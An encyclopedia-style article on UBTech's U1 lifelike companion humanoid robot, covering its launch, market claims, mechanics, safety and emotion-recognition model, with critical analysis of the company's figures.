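# The UBTech U1 Humanoid Companion Robot

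## What the U1 is and where it came from

The U1 is a life-size humanoid robot with silicone skin and a human face. The Chinese company UBTech sells it to adults for companionship and conversation. UBTech unveiled it in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026 under UWORLD, a consumer humanoid brand it had announced a few weeks earlier. The male version is 183 cm tall and the female version 168 cm, according to *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026). Staff at the launch told Chang that the robot can hold a conversation and keep eye contact with its user.

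UBTech offers a U1 Lite with a partial body, a U1 Pro with a full body and a U1 Ultra with a full body and powered movement, at prices from 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) to 990,000 yuan. Only the Ultra walks, while the Lite and Pro stay where they are placed and have soft joints that their owner can pose, according to a report from the launch by the Chinese news site ifeng's technology desk (凤凰网科技), *不做家务、只陪聊天，最高99万元的仿生机器人真要进家了* (2026).

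UBTech says the U1 has 88 degrees of freedom, meaning 88 independent ways its parts can move. A neck that can turn left and right and also nod, for example, has two. The robot converses using a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. UBTech says it built the model to infer what the user feels. The U1 is a form of companion AI, a term for any chatbot or robot designed for a lasting personal relationship with its user. Most companion AI so far has been chatbots on phones.

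UBTech aims the U1 mainly at people who live alone and older people. In its launch release, UBTECH (2026) counted more than 90 million adults living alone in China and 118 million "empty-nest" seniors, whose children have moved out. humanoid.guide's *UBTech U1 humanoid companion targets seniors and singles*, which relays a report by the French site Futura Sciences, puts the target groups at 120 million singles and 320 million people over 60. The figures differ because they cover different groups (a single person may live with parents, and many people over 60 live with their children), and none of them measures how many people want a robot. UBTech also hopes to sell the U1 to businesses for reception desks, elder care, exhibitions and research.

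The U1 does no housework. The trade column 节点AI (2026), in *优必选周剑：超仿生机器人订单破万，最低11.98万起*, reports that the robot is not meant to sweep, cook or do laundry, and eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* (2026) adds that UBTech did not design it to climb stairs. UBTech's own release ends its list of uses with "premium domestic service applications", but that phrase probably describes an ambition. The company concedes that a mature all-round household robot is at least five to ten years away, as 文 (2026) reported in *优必选推出三款超仿生人形机器人* the day after the launch.

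### A maker of factory robots

James Zhou (Zhou Jian in Chinese) founded UBTech in March 2012 and remains its chairman and chief executive. The company is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, and Chang describes it as the world's first publicly traded maker of humanoid robots. Michael Tam, the chief brand officer, is also general manager of UWORLD and heads the consumer robot division.

UBTECH first became known for small classroom and entertainment robots, such as the Alpha, which it showed at the IFA trade fair in Berlin in 2017. It is now known for its Walker S series of factory humanoids. The current model, the Walker S2, has 52 degrees of freedom, handles loads of up to 15 kg and changes its own battery in three minutes, according to UBTECH's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). Walkers move bins, sort parts and inspect finished work. *UBTech*,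 by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, lists the carmakers BYD, Geely and FAW-Volkswagen and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn among the companies that have used them.

In 2025 this business grew from almost nothing. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year, up from three in 2024, according to Bamboo Works' *Full Truck Alliance does infrastructure* (2026). Revenue from them, including services, rose from 35.6 million to 820.6 million yuan, or 41% of the company's total of 2,001 million. UBTech still lost 789.8 million yuan over the year. The growth continued into 2026. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 28 August, reports sales of another 921 full-size humanoids, 590.3 million yuan of revenue from them and a half-year loss of 338.8 million.

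Sources differ on the 2025 volume. MERICS says UBTech produced 500 Walkers "last year", less than half the number in the company's results. The higher figure is the better one to use because UBTech also reports that deliveries of the Walker S2 alone reached the thousand-unit level. The lower figure may reflect an earlier count.

UBTech said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 is at most half as efficient as a human worker, which MERICS takes as a sign that humanoids are still close to the prototype stage. Airbus, which agreed in 2026 to buy Walkers for aircraft assembly, calls the project an early test of the concept. UBTech aims to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027. In its August filing, the company reported that robots controlled by its newest software succeed only 75% of the time when loading and unloading parts in the laboratory.

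### The turn to the home

UBTech announced the UWORLD brand on 20 May 2026. The brand was to cover family companionship, help with education and "daily life services", according to CnTechPost's *Chinese robot maker UBTech expands into consumer market with new brand* (2026). Its first product, the U1, was much narrower in scope. UWORLD opened pre-sales on the shopping site JD.com on 2 June, as Gasgoo's *UBTech Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robot Pre-orders Surpass 2,110 Units* (2026) reported, four weeks before most of the public had seen the robot.

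The launch event followed in Shenzhen on 30 June. A robot in a black-and-white lace dress waltzed with a man on stage, and a line of robots later walked a catwalk. 凤凰网科技 reported that they occasionally stumbled. 节点AI found that most of the robots on show stood still or moved only the upper body. UBTech reported a total of 13,361 orders, all of which were reservations. Foreign coverage began on 1 July with reports by the news agency AFP and the *South China Morning Post*, and most readers outside China first heard of the U1 then.

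Zhou used the event to present what he calls a strategy of human–robot symbiosis, which has three stages. In the first, robots take over dangerous and repetitive work. In the second, they enter daily life and provide companionship and other services. For the third, the Chinese-language report *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (杜, 2026) states that Zhou predicted humans and machines will merge deeply and without boundaries, while UBTech's English release describes only "increasingly seamless interaction" between the two. Zhou also suggested that once robots are everywhere, people will live on a guaranteed basic income, earnings from creative work and dividends from the labour of machines.

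UBTech also has a corporate timetable, which assigns 2012 to 2022 to developing the core technology and 2023 to 2033 to bringing humanoids to consumers. The U1 belongs to the second stage and to the second decade. The first stage is not over, however, because a factory robot with half the output of a worker has not yet taken over the repetitive work. UBTech is pursuing both aims at once.

UBTech turned to home robots even though its factory business had just grown more than twentyfold. Zhou told reporters after the launch that factory robots may one day become interchangeable hardware, because every manufacturer's machine will be able to carry boxes and drive screws, while a home robot can be an entry point to other services. For example, a robot could learn from everyday chat that its owner likes the singer Jay Chou and then mention that concert tickets are on sale. Zhou said that the U1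 makes money at its present price but that he cares more about continuing income from such services. Tam gave data as another reason. He said that models of emotion are short of training material, which only robots in real use can supply.

There is also a technical reason, which neither man stressed. A Walker costs about 500,000 yuan to make, according to CnTechPost, and UBTech does not expect to cut the cost of a robot to $20,000 until some time between 2028 and 2032. A household robot that does chores would need most of what makes a Walker expensive, and would have to be more reliable. A robot that sits and talks needs far less. The U1 Lite sells for under a quarter of what a Walker costs to build, and the lack of working legs must account for a good part of the difference.

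UBTech already sells cat-litter boxes, pet feeders and lawnmowers to consumers, although 杜 presents UWORLD as the step that completes the company's move from business customers to private ones. Consumer robots and devices brought in 22.7% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Selling full-size humanoids to households is new for the company, and that market barely existed. *UBTech’s UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* (Cheng, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that less than 0.8%, or fewer than 150 robots, went to private homes. More than 90% went to industrial settings.

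Cheng cites an estimate by the brokerage Guotai Junan Securities that potential Chinese demand for companion robots is close to 1 trillion yuan. The actual market for smart companion robots of every kind was 12.86 billion yuan in 2025. Tam also spoke of a trillion-yuan market for lifelike humanoids by 2036. These are estimates of how much people might spend if the product succeeds, so they are weak evidence that it will.

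Zhou nonetheless told reporters that humanoids would bring in more than 80% of UBTech's revenue in 2026. In the first half, humanoids of all sizes brought in 49%. If revenue from the company's other businesses holds steady, reaching 80% for the year would take about 4.5 billion yuan of humanoid revenue in the second half, roughly seven times the first-half figure. The August filing describes the U1 series more cautiously than Zhou did on stage, as "exploring the direction of consumer-grade companionship".

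### The "world's first" claim

UBTech advertises the U1 as a world first, but its wording of the claim has changed several times. When pre-sales opened in June, the company called it the world's first full-size ultra-bionic humanoid robot, without mentioning how many it could make. The headline of the July release added "mass-produced", while the text below it more cautiously called the series the first "designed for mass production". AFP used the more cautious wording and attributed it to the company in a story published as Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). In Chinese, 杜 reported a different claim, that the U1 is the only robot of its kind in the world that its maker has the capacity to produce at scale. Some later coverage dropped the qualifications. Open Magazine's *China Just Built a Robot That Wants to Be Your Friend*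 (2026) introduced the U1 as the first mass-produced humanoid companion robot, without attributing the claim to UBTech.

In its sales statistics, UBTech counts a robot as "full-size" if it is more than 160 cm tall and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The male and female U1 are both taller than that. UBTech applies the label to the whole series, but it fits the Lite poorly, since that model has only a partial body and weighs less than 14 kg. "Ultra-bionic" is UBTech's own term for a robot that closely imitates human skin, face and proportions, and no outside standard defines how close the imitation must be.

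The claim is false if it leaves out mass production. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and the company Kokoro showed the Actroid, a silicone-skinned android resembling a young woman, in 2003, and Ishiguro presented the Geminoid, a life-size copy of himself, in 2006. Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong followed in 2016 with Sophia, whose face became familiar from television. These machines could do much less than UBTech promises for the U1, and an operator controlled the Geminoid remotely, which would disqualify it under UBTech's definition of full-size. But they were lifelike, human-scale humanoids, and they preceded the U1 by more than a decade.

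As of 30 June, UBTech had not yet mass-produced the U1, but it hoped to deliver the reserved robots before the end of the year. Zhou admitted at the launch that workers had planted the early robots' eyebrows and eyelashes by hand, and that his team was still working out how to automate this so that thousands of faces would come out alike. In its 2025 results, UBTech described about a thousand Walker S2s as "small-scale mass production". By that measure, the U1 would need deliveries in the thousands to count as mass-produced.

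"Designed for mass production" is harder to refute because it describes an intention, but UBTech was not the first company with that intention. Hanson Robotics announced in January 2021 that it would begin factory production of Sophia and three other models that year. Zhou's target for the U1 is 10,000 deliveries in 2026. If UBTech meets that target, it will have a good case for being the first to make lifelike, adult-sized humanoids in such numbers, a narrower distinction than the one it advertised in June.

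## Joints, motors, face and skin

The two cheaper versions of the U1 have a motorised head on a body that barely moves by itself. UBTech's main figure for the body, 88 degrees of freedom, obscures this because it includes both active degrees of freedom, which are driven by motors, and passive ones, which move only when a person moves them, like the elbow of a shop mannequin. The company's launch release gives the total for the whole series without separating the two kinds.

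Press reports differ on how many of the joints are active. Chang wrote of "88 servo joints", which would make all of them active, because a servo is a motor that turns to a set position and holds it. Cheng wrote of "88 bionic joints", which could include passive ones. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, in an article that 36Kr translated, reported 24 active and 64 passive degrees of freedom.

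Zhidongxi's version is almost certainly right for the cheaper models. 文 also gives 24 active degrees of freedom for the Lite, and more than 60 for the Ultra. The Pro is probably close to the Lite, since it cannot walk either and 文 mentions only better expressions and neck movement. "Servo joints" is therefore wrong for the Lite and very probably for the Pro. Even for the Ultra, the reported figure is "more than 60", which does not support 88.

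The robot's weight supports the same conclusion. The June listing on JD.com gave 42 kg for the 183 cm male robot and 35.2 kg for the 168 cm female one, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Launches Pre-sales for Full-size Hyper-bionic Humanoid Robot on JD.com*. UBTech's Walker C1, a humanoid for reception and entertainment work, is 164 cm tall, weighs 55 kg and has 53 degrees of freedom, according to IT之家's *优必选发布人形机器人Walker C1* (2026). The male U1 is 19 cm taller but 13 kg lighter. Motors and gears are heavy, so a robot with 35 more powered joints than the C1 would be unlikely to weigh less.

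### How the 88 might add up

Most of the motors appear to be in the head. *“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？* (罗, 2026) reports that Jiao Jichao, the UBTech vice-president who runs its humanoid research institute, said the head servos have 19 degrees of freedom. *人形机器人踩上“百万级”门槛* (李, 2026) describes the same 19 active degrees of freedom, along with a 33-axis network of artificial tendons in the face. If those 19 are among the Lite's 24, only five motors remain for everything else. This is an inference from separately published figures, because UBTech's release doesn't list the motors.

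The rest can be estimated from the Walker C1, which has 14 degrees of freedom in the arms, 12 in the legs, three in the waist and trunk and two in the neck. UBTech may well have given the U1 a similar skeleton. The *U1 Pro* entry in Humanoid.Guide's robot database lists 24 degrees of freedom for the hands. Adding the face gives 33 + 24 + 14 + 12 + 3 + 2 = 88. If this estimate is right, the five remaining motors drive the neck and waist, and the arms, hands and legs have no motors.

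The exact match could be a coincidence. The database entry is labelled "Not Verified" and lists a top speed of 5 km/h for a robot that cannot walk. But the same skeleton also fits the Ultra. Motors in its arms, legs, waist and neck would raise the total from the head's 19 to 50, and motorised fingers could take it past 60. The estimate also suggests that the Lite, which has no legs, cannot have 88 degrees of freedom of any kind.

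Reporters' observations at the launch are consistent with a robot of this sort. 凤凰网科技 found that the robots on display could only blink and tilt their heads, and compared them to silicone dolls with moving heads. Those that moved their upper bodies would have needed little more than a powered waist. The Ultra is clearly built differently, and probably shares much of its body with the Walker C1, which UBTech unveiled eight days earlier and promoted as able to waltz with a person. Reports also list the same onboard computing power for both robots, 2,070 trillion operations per second.

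The table below shows what each version can do. The two weights come from a listing that did not specify a version, but they fit the Pro better than a robot with powered legs.

| | U1 Lite | U1 Pro | U1 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Upper body only | Full body | Full body |
| Weight | Under 14 kg | Probably 42 kg (male) and 35.2 kg (female) | Probably more than the Pro |
| Active degrees of freedom | 24 | Probably about 24 | More than 60 |
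| Moves by itself | Face and head, perhaps the waist | The same, with better neck movement | Also arms and legs |
| Walking | No | No | Yes, on flat floors |
| Posing by hand | Yes | Yes | Not the main way it moves |

Degrees of freedom are a misleading way to compare the U1 with other humanoids. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree counts only joint motors in *G1* (2025), the brochure for its 130 cm humanoid, and lists 23 to 43 depending on the configuration. By that method the U1 Lite would have 24, near the bottom of the G1's range, although the G1 is a 35 kg walking robot. A robot builder told 谢 (2026), in *优必选超仿生机器人亮相*, that the U1's 88 degrees of freedom are probably concentrated in the face at the expense of the limbs. The reported numbers support this, since the head would have about four-fifths of the Lite's motors.

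UBTech also claims that the 88 degrees of freedom and the neck let the U1 replicate "up to 90% of fundamental human movements". The Chinese reports omit the "up to". The release does not list the movements or explain how UBTech counted them. Almost any list would include walking, standing up, reaching and grasping, and a Pro with five motors below the face could perform few of them. It could hold many of them as poses if its owner arranged its limbs, and UBTech may be counting those poses. Or it may be counting facial expressions and neck positions, which Cheng's account includes among the movements.

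The claim is at least conceivable for the Ultra. 李 writes that it can run and jump, but reporters at the launch described only dancing and walking. According to eWeek, UBTech did not design the U1 for uneven ground. Without a list, the 90% figure is not a measurement of any version.

### The neck and the face

The neck matters more in a robot that sits still than in one built to work. UBTech calls the U1's neck a dual-pivot cervical spine. A human neck bends along several vertebrae, whereas a robot head on a single joint swings like a lid. Two pivots let the robot move its head forward or back without changing the angle of its face, as a person does when leaning in to listen. Cheng reports that the neck also locks itself when the power is off. This keeps the head from dropping onto the chest when the battery runs out, which would be unpleasant to see in a robot with a human face.

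Cameras behind the eyes let the robot follow its user. According to 南方+'s *超仿生人形机器人来了，售价11.98万起* (2026), James Zhou said the aim is for the eyes to move wherever the user goes. This seems to work to some extent. In *最高近百万元的“赛博伴侣”，谁会买单？*, 郑 and 胡 (2026) felt that the robot was gazing at them but found its blinking unnatural.

The head contains 2,000 to 3,000 parts, which Jiao put at 60% to 70% of the number in an entire Walker S2. The servos must fit inside a human-sized skull without overheating. They pull on a steel mechanism under a layer of silicone, and the silicone causes most of the difficulty. Unlike a rigid part, which moves exactly as far as its motor pushes it, silicone stretches, bunches and springs back, so doubling the motor's movement does not double the size of the smile.

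UBTech collects data on how the skin moves at different motor positions and trains software to correct for the difference. The software must also make different robots' faces move the same way, even though no two pieces of silicone stretch exactly alike. To match expressions to words, Jiao's team generated digital people in a simulator and used their faces as training data. This also meant the team didn't have to collect recordings of customers.

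Sources disagree on how many expressions the head can make. Jiao told 罗 that it can make more than 30 "micro-expressions", and 李 gives the same number. Cheng's article gives more than 300, in four categories. Psychologists use "micro-expression" for an involuntary expression that lasts a fraction of a second, while UBTech seems to mean any small movement of the face. 李 and Cheng both call their figures "composite" expressions, so the difference is probably not that 30 counts basic movements and 300 counts combinations. The lower number is safer because a named engineer gave it. Neither number is a mechanical limit, since 19 motors with only two positions each would allow more than 500,000 combinations.

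A better measure would be whether people recognise the expressions. Wataru Sato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Android for Emotional Interaction*, using Nikola, an android head with a boy's face and 29 actuators for facial movement alone. Trained coders first compared its individual facial movements with a standard catalogue of human ones and found 17 that Nikola produced properly. Volunteers then looked at photographs of its expressions for six basic emotions and identified each emotion more often than chance. A third study varied the speed of the expressions and found that the most natural speed depended on the emotion. UBTech's release reports no test of this kind for the U1, whose head has fewer actuators.

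### Lips and speech

UBTech says its controller keeps the delay between speech and lip movement within 20 milliseconds. If that is the delay a listener sees, nobody should notice it. In the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.1359, which television broadcasters use, the detection threshold is about 45 milliseconds when the sound leads the picture and 125 milliseconds when it lags. People tolerate late sound better, probably because sound travels more slowly than light and so they are used to hearing it late.

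凤凰网科技 reported from the launch that the robots' lips and speech were hard to synchronise. 郑 and 胡 saw the mouth move only slightly. It seemed to follow the words, but less fluently than a person's would. 王 (2026), in *优必选揭晓超仿生机器人U1系列定价*, found the expressions somewhat mechanical and noticed that the conversation stuttered slightly. 罗, by contrast, noticed no delay in the speech and found the blinking, head turns and expressions natural. He may have seen a different robot or a better demonstration, and the display models may not have had the software that UBTech will ship.

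The company's figure and the reporters' impressions could both be accurate. The speech software turns a sentence into sound and a sequence of mouth shapes, and then the controller moves the motors that pull the silicone. Twenty milliseconds might cover only the controller's part. The mouth shapes also have to be right, because viewers expect closed lips for a "b" and rounded ones for an "o", and the wrong shape looks badly dubbed even when the timing is correct. Jiao named matching mouth and expression to meaning as one of the three main difficulties of lifelike robots, along with weight and the size of the head servos. The pause before the robot answers is separate from this delay and depends on its language model.

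### Skin and battery

Reporters praised the U1's skin more than any other part of the robot. UBTech said the full-size models have visible pores, blood vessels and fingerprints, according to Humanoid.Guide's *UBTech unveils U1 humanoids for companion robot market*, which relays a Reuters report. 凤凰网科技 reported visible lines on the lips and veins on the hands, and manicured nails on some of the female robots. Part of the effect came from make-up, which UBTech hired outside designers to do. Staff asked visitors not to touch the faces because the make-up would rub off.

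The material was less convincing to the touch, or at least impressions of it varied more. 罗 thought it responded almost like human skin and the 南方+ reporter found it somewhat elastic, while 郑 and 胡 called it slightly sticky, as silicone tends to be. None of them mentioned warmth.

Cheng reports that flexible sensors in the skin register where and how hard someone touches it, so the robot can respond physically to a hug or to a person leaning on it. The Ultra might respond by putting an arm around the person. If the motor estimate above is right, a Lite or Pro could not return a hug and could respond only with its face, neck, voice and possibly a small movement of the trunk.

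The battery lasts two to four hours. Critics in China objected that this was not enough to get through a night, and UBTech replied that it was typical of full-size humanoids, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). Unitree's figure for its G1, about two hours, supports UBTech's reply. But a walking robot spends much of its energy on moving its legs and keeping its balance, and the Lite and Pro do neither. A smart speaker, which stays plugged in, would be a fairer comparison for them. Whether an owner can keep a U1 plugged in may depend on heat, since the robot builder 谢 interviewed said the casing tends to get hot while charging.

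### The uncanny valley

A lifelike face may unsettle people in a way that a metal one would not. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed that people like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost human. Affection then abruptly turns to unease, and returns only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley and thought that movement would deepen it. He advised designers to stop before the valley and build robots that were appealing but obviously artificial, whereas UBTech is trying to make a robot lifelike enough to cross it.

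Mori offered the idea as a conjecture, without data. Maya Mathur and David Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, tested it with photographs of 80 real robots' faces. Likability fell as the faces came close to human, then rose again for the most human ones. The dip also appeared in a game in which participants decided how much money to entrust to each robot. That result is more serious for the U1, because people are supposed to confide in it. However, the study used still photographs, so its findings may not fully apply to a robot that moves and talks.

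The U1 may be most likely to seem uncanny when it moves. In *The thing that should not be*, Ayse Saygin, Thierry Chaminade, Hiroshi Ishiguro and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while they watched videos of a woman, an android made to resemble her, and the same android with its skin removed. The android with skin, the only one of the three to combine a human appearance with mechanical motion, produced a distinctive response. The researchers suggested that this response reflected a failed prediction that a body that looked human would move like one. Brain scans do not measure dislike, so the study supports an explanation of the uncanny valley more than it supports the valley's existence.

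Jari Kätsyri and colleagues (2015) reviewed the experiments and also found mixed support for Mori's curve. They found better support for the narrower idea that mismatched features, such as artificial eyes in a realistic face, cause the unease. Fine pores and stiff blinking are such a mismatch. If that idea is right, UBTech could make the U1 more disturbing by improving its skin faster than its motors.

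Familiarity might make a humanlike robot less eerie. In *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley*, Jakub Złotowski and colleagues (2015) had people meet either a Geminoid or a plainly mechanical robot several times, instead of looking at pictures. Both robots seemed less eerie after repeated meetings. This is encouraging for UBTech, whose customers would see the robot daily, but a few laboratory sessions are weak evidence of how people would feel after years of living with it. They also can't show how visitors would react, or a child who came upon the robot in the dark.

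At the launch, some visitors told 南方+ that the robots were realistic enough to cause a little of this unease. The 凤凰网科技 reporter felt it less and was reminded more of a doll. If that impression is common, the robots on show were not yet humanlike enough to fall into the uncanny valley.

### Physical safety in the home

The main physical hazard of a Lite or Pro is its weight. Neither has powered limbs, so they cannot strike anyone or crush a hand in their grip, though the moving parts of the neck and jaw could pinch. Someone has to lift the robot from the box, seat it, dress it and move it. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends that workers lift no more than 23 kg, even under ideal conditions. The female robot exceeds this by half and the male by more than four-fifths, and a loose-jointed body is harder to carry than a box. Older people who live alone would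 struggle to do this, so the Lite, at under 14 kg, suits them much better.

A full-size robot can also fall. If a rigid body 183 cm tall topples from standing, its head hits the floor at about 26 km/h. Soft joints would fold and slow the fall, but propping the robot upright near a small child or a frail parent would still be risky, so it is safer seated.

Powered legs make the problem harder. Factories protect workers from a robot arm by cutting its power when something goes wrong, but a walking robot collapses without power. If it stays powered, it may take a sudden step to regain its balance. The Ultras that stumbled on the catwalk had a clear stage around them, while a living room can have rugs and pets in the way. 文 reports that UBTech is aiming the Ultra at care facilities and high-end reception work, where staff can supervise it, so few may end up in private homes.

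Wear is also a concern for all three versions. Zhou Di, a senior engineer whom 郑 and 胡 interviewed, warned that joints with many degrees of freedom may break down easily and that nobody yet knows how durable the robot is. A failed servo in the head would probably cause a drooping eyelid or a crooked mouth, while one in the Ultra's leg could make the robot fall.

The standard ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers hazards of personal care robots, such as charging, instability and contact with people. In its release, UBTech promises an "end-to-end safety framework" but names no standard and gives no limits for force, speed or surface temperature. At the launch, the company acknowledged that safety protection in humanoid robots still needs improvement.

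## How the robot reads emotion and answers

The U1's conversation runs on Resonance-LM, an emotion model that fits its replies to the feelings it infers. UBTech's launch release calls it the world's first emotion-aware language model designed for long-term companionship. That claim is narrow enough to be hard to disprove, but the aim is not new. Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce* (2020), by Li Zhou and colleagues, describes how it was built to recognise users' emotions and keep them engaged over the long term. XiaoIce had no body, however, so it could not watch its user come into a room.

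### From a late arrival to a reply

UBTech's example is a user who comes home late from work. The company has described what the robot senses, how it responds and roughly how quickly. The steps in between are partly inferred here from how engineers usually build such systems.

Besides the cameras behind its eyes, the robot has chest sensors and microphones, according to Deccan Chronicle. UBTech says it responds without a wake word (a phrase that activates a device), so its cameras or microphones must already be running when the user arrives. Software can find a face and estimate posture from the images, and extract words and the voice's pitch, pace and loudness from the sound. *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思* (顾, 2026) also relays a claim that the robot can feel its user's heartbeat during a hug. A heartbeat is weak evidence of any particular emotion, since anger, joy and climbing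 stairs all speed it up.

The emotion model then assigns a state, perhaps "tired" or "disappointed", though UBTech's release does not list the states. Engineers commonly build this step in one of two ways. They can use separate programs to analyse the face, voice and words, and pass the results to the language model as text, or they can train a single model to take in sound and pictures directly. The first method is cheaper, but it discards information. If a program labels a sigh of relief "tired", the language model receives the label but not the sound that could correct it. UBTech has not said which method it uses.

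The robot then uses two systems that work at different speeds. The fast system is a quick model on the robot that reacts within about half a second, for example by turning the head and greeting the user. The slow system, a large model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), works out a fuller reply, which can draw on what the robot has stored about earlier evenings. Cheng reports that the two together should also track how the user's emotions change over a long relationship. *MER-R1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also combines slow and fast thinking to reason about emotion.

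Finally, the robot speaks the reply and moves its lips and face to match. Doing all this at once is difficult. *U-Mind* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing real-time systems either produce only one kind of output or reason less well and match speech and movement poorly. In UBTech's demonstration footage of two robots on a sofa talking with an older person, 顾 found the robots' language fluent and natural but their faces clearly stiff. *机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that people in the industry had named the naturalness of the emotion software as one of the product's main hurdles before the launch.

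A robot without a wake word must also decide whether to speak. A chatbot on a phone rarely has to, because the user opens the app when they want to talk. Someone who comes home late may want to be comforted or left alone, and could look much the same either way. UBTech says the robot decides for itself when to step in, but has not explained how.

### Half a second in conversation

Half a second is a fast response for a machine, but people usually answer sooner. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), by Tanya Stivers and colleagues, measured how quickly people answer yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds, with language averages ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A robot that took 500 milliseconds would be slower than the average speaker of any of the ten, though only slightly for Danish. The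 study did not include Mandarin.

People answer this quickly because they start preparing before the other person has finished. According to Stephen Levinson and Francisco Torreira's *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015), preparing even a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds. Many voice assistants instead wait for a silence to confirm that the user has finished. UBTech's release does not specify when its 500 milliseconds begin. If they begin after the U1 has waited half a second for that silence, the user will wait a full second.

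A gap of that length can change how a reply sounds. Felicia Roberts, Piera Margutti and Shoji Takano (2011) played recorded conversations to speakers of English, Italian and Japanese, and varied the silence before a person agreed to a request. Listeners in all three groups thought the person was less willing when the silence was longer. A companion robot that paused for a second before saying it was glad to see its owner might sound insincere.

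王 noticed a slight stutter in the conversation at the launch but did not time it, and 罗 noticed no delay. Both reports are compatible with UBTech's figure of 500 milliseconds because it applies only to the fast system. UBTech has published no time for the slow system, which is the more likely cause of a noticeable pause. The fast system could cover a second or two of that pause with a nod or a "hmm", but not a long delay.

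### What runs on the robot

Chang reported that the emotion model runs locally on a Rockchip RK3588 processor and that the robot stores user data on the device. Zhidongxi reported more than 200 TOPS (trillion operations per second) of computing power on board, plus a large model in the cloud. The 200 TOPS figure cannot be for the RK3588 alone, because SpecPicks, a site that lists computer hardware, rates the part of that processor that runs AI models at up to 6 TOPS.

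The RK3588 could run part of the system. A typical image-recognition network needs about 8 billion operations per picture, so analysing 30 pictures a second would take 0.24 TOPS, or 4% of the chip's rated capacity. The chip can also run a small language model for short replies, but it cannot run the slow system. Its "hundreds of billions" of parameters means at least 200 billion, which would fill 100 gigabytes of memory even if compressed to four bits each. The RK3588 board that SpecPicks lists has at most 16 gigabytes. Chang's report therefore makes sense only if it refers to the fast system or to a small emotion-recognition program.

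Other humanoids have several computers, and the U1 may as well. LimX Dynamics, another Chinese robot maker, uses an RK3588 to control one humanoid's movements and offers a separate backpack computer rated at 275 TOPS. AgiBot's *On-board Computer* lists separate units for movement, interaction and software development in the company's X2 Ultra. A U1 with an RK3588 for some tasks and a stronger processor for others would fit both Chang's report and Zhidongxi's.

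A later article on 凤凰网科技 identifies the stronger processor as an NVIDIA Jetson Orin and assigns it to the Ultra. NVIDIA sells seven Orin modules with different capacities, rated at up to 275 TOPS, and the one in AgiBot's robot provides 157. The article may also have the wrong version of the U1, because it gives the Ultra the same weights as the JD.com listing while noting that JD.com was selling only the Pro. Humanoid.Guide's unverified database entry lists 200 TOPS for the Pro, which is what NVIDIA claims for one of its larger Orin modules. Other reports give the Ultra 2,070 TOPS, which is far beyond any Orin but matches NVIDIA's newer Jetson Thor. Most likely, then, the Pro has an Orin, the Ultra has a Thor, and the RK3588 does smaller jobs in at least one version.

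The slow system almost certainly runs in a data centre. The largest Orin has 64 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 200 billion parameters. The Thor has 128 gigabytes and could just hold one, but would probably run it too slowly for conversation. tech360.tv's *UBTECH Launches UWORLD Humanoid Robots for Domestic Companionship* reported before the launch that each robot connects to cloud services over Wi-Fi. According to 顾, customers could begin talking to their robot in UBTech's phone app on launch day, months before they could expect delivery, so UBTech must have a version of the conversation software that does not need the robot's processors.

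If the home internet connection failed, the robot would probably have only its fast system, which gives short replies. Because the robot also uses a cloud model, at least some of what the user says leaves the house, even if the robot keeps its main records locally.

### More than 20 states, over 90% accuracy

Michael Tam said the model recognises more than 20 fine-grained emotional states with over 90% accuracy. Humanoid.Guide pointed out that the Reuters report of this claim describes no test set, operating conditions or outside validation. UBTech's release also omits these details, along with who the test subjects were and how UBTech established what they were feeling.

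Without these facts, the 90% figure could describe an excellent system or a useless one. If nine-tenths of the recordings in a test showed people in a neutral mood, a program that always answered "neutral" would be 90% accurate. If the test contained 20 equally common states, guessing would be right 5% of the time, and a score of 90% would be remarkable. The score also depends on who was tested, because a model usually does better on faces and voices from its training data than on those of strangers. The setting matters too, because a quiet, well-lit laboratory is much easier than a dim living room with the television on.

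The labels, which are the answers a test treats as correct, are harder to get right. Researchers can label a recording with the emotion they told an actor to play, the judgement of people who watched it, or the subject's own account. A model that agrees with the viewers 90% of the time has learned to reproduce their judgements, including any mistakes about what the person felt.

Published results make UBTech's figure look high. In one task at MER2025, a research competition, systems sorted clips from Chinese films and television into six emotions using the picture, the sound and the words. *ECMF* (Juewen Hu and colleagues, 2025) scored 87.5%, compared with 78.6% for the organisers' own system. *More Is Better* (Jun Xie and colleagues, 2025) scored 87.7% and came second. Both results are F-scores, which penalise missed cases as well as false alarms, so they are not strictly comparable with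 plain accuracy. But the task should be easier than UBTech's, because it has six emotions rather than 20 and actors express them for an audience.

Scores fall when the categories are finer. Zheng Lian and colleagues built a specialised model, *AffectGPT* (2025), and tested it on nine collections of recordings. It scored about 79% on two collections that use a few basic emotions, but 62.5% on one that required it to name subtler emotions in its own words.

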